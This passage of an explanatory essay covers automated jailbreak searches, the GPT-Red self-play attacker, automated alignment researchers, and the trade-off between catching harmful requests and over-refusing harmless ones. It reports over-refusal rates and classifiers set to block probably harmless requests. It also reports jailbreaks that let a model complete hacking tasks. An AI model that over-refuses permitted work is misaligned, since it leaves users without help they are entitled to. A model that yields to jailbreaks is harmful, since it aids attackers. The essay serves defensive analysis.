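Developers now use automated attackers to find jailbreaks before other people do. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. This search would take about three days on 10,000 GPUs, but an attacker with eight would need ten years, so this kind of automation favours whoever has the most hardware.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards in place, the jailbroken model completed 10 per cent of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With the blocking switched off, it completed 83 per cent, almost the same as without the jailbreak. The fall from 10 per cent to zero applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI's success in every round suggests that there were still others to find, even though the developer could search much harder than most attackers.

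Attackers can also automate their search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI also uses this contest in training. Its attacker model, GPT-Red, improves through self-play, in which models learn by competing with each other. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist the attacks GPT-Red finds. With Astra, the share of hidden-instruction attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the attacks now succeed one-eighteenth as often. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need 330 for an even chance of success, up from 18.

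Astra was trained against GPT-Red, so this figure alone doesn't show how it would do against other attackers. OpenAI therefore also tested it against attackers not used in its training, including some that adjusted their strategy during a conversation, and it again did better than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This guards against the problem seen in some of the Core War programs, which lost to old opponents.

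AI can also take over some of the research into new defences. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each looked for ways to train a model out of one unwanted behaviour, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks. They significantly reduced all ten behaviours tested while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

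The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the automated researchers had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large, which is better evidence than a higher score on the benchmark they were trying to improve. But Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that researchers already knew how to measure. A new type of jailbreak has no benchmark when somebody finds it, so a person or another system first has to notice it and work out how to test for it. In the invented case, automated researchers could shorten the three days from noticing the jailbreak to having a counter, but not the five days before it was noticed.

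### What a faster response costs

Developers can often block a jailbreak fastest by blocking everything that resembles it. Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those and not the dangerous ones.

Because most users are harmless, even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose that a model gets a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful:

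| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 950 | 9,990 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 3% | 990 | 29,970 |

The stricter classifier stops 40 more harmful requests, but it also blocks nearly 20,000 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful one. This may be worthwhile if one of the 40 could lead to a serious attack. But the extra blocking also frustrates programmers and security staff, who may then switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

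OpenAI's biology tests show the same trade-off in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 8.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it answered 5.7 per cent of the most dangerous requests unsafely, up from 4.2 per cent. These figures do not count the effect of the classifiers, which block some of the unsafe answers. Better training can improve both rates at once, as OpenAI reports for Astra, but it takes longer than tightening a classifier.

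Developers can reduce the harm from false refusals by offering a weaker model for blocked requests. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI lets users retry theirs on a less capable model. Both companies also give vetted security specialists wider access. These measures let a developer block suspicious requests quickly and refine the classifier later, while most users still get an answer.

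A quick counter may also fit the known jailbreak too closely. The classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases might be much less effective against a technique that nobody has reported. If a developer judges its response only by whether the reported jailbreak still works, the response will look faster and more successful than it is. Testing the counter against new variants takes more time, but it shows roughly how long an attacker would need to get around it.

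A faster cycle of attacks and updates leaves less time for people to check it. If a detector labels its own training data and mistakes a new jailbreak for a harmless request, the next version will learn that such requests are harmless. *JailbreaksOverTime* avoided this problem because jailbreaks changed slowly. If automated attackers make them change faster, developers will need more labels from people and have less time to collect them.

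Hosting adds to this risk because a faulty classifier reaches every user at once unless the developer releases it in stages, as Google does with Chrome updates.
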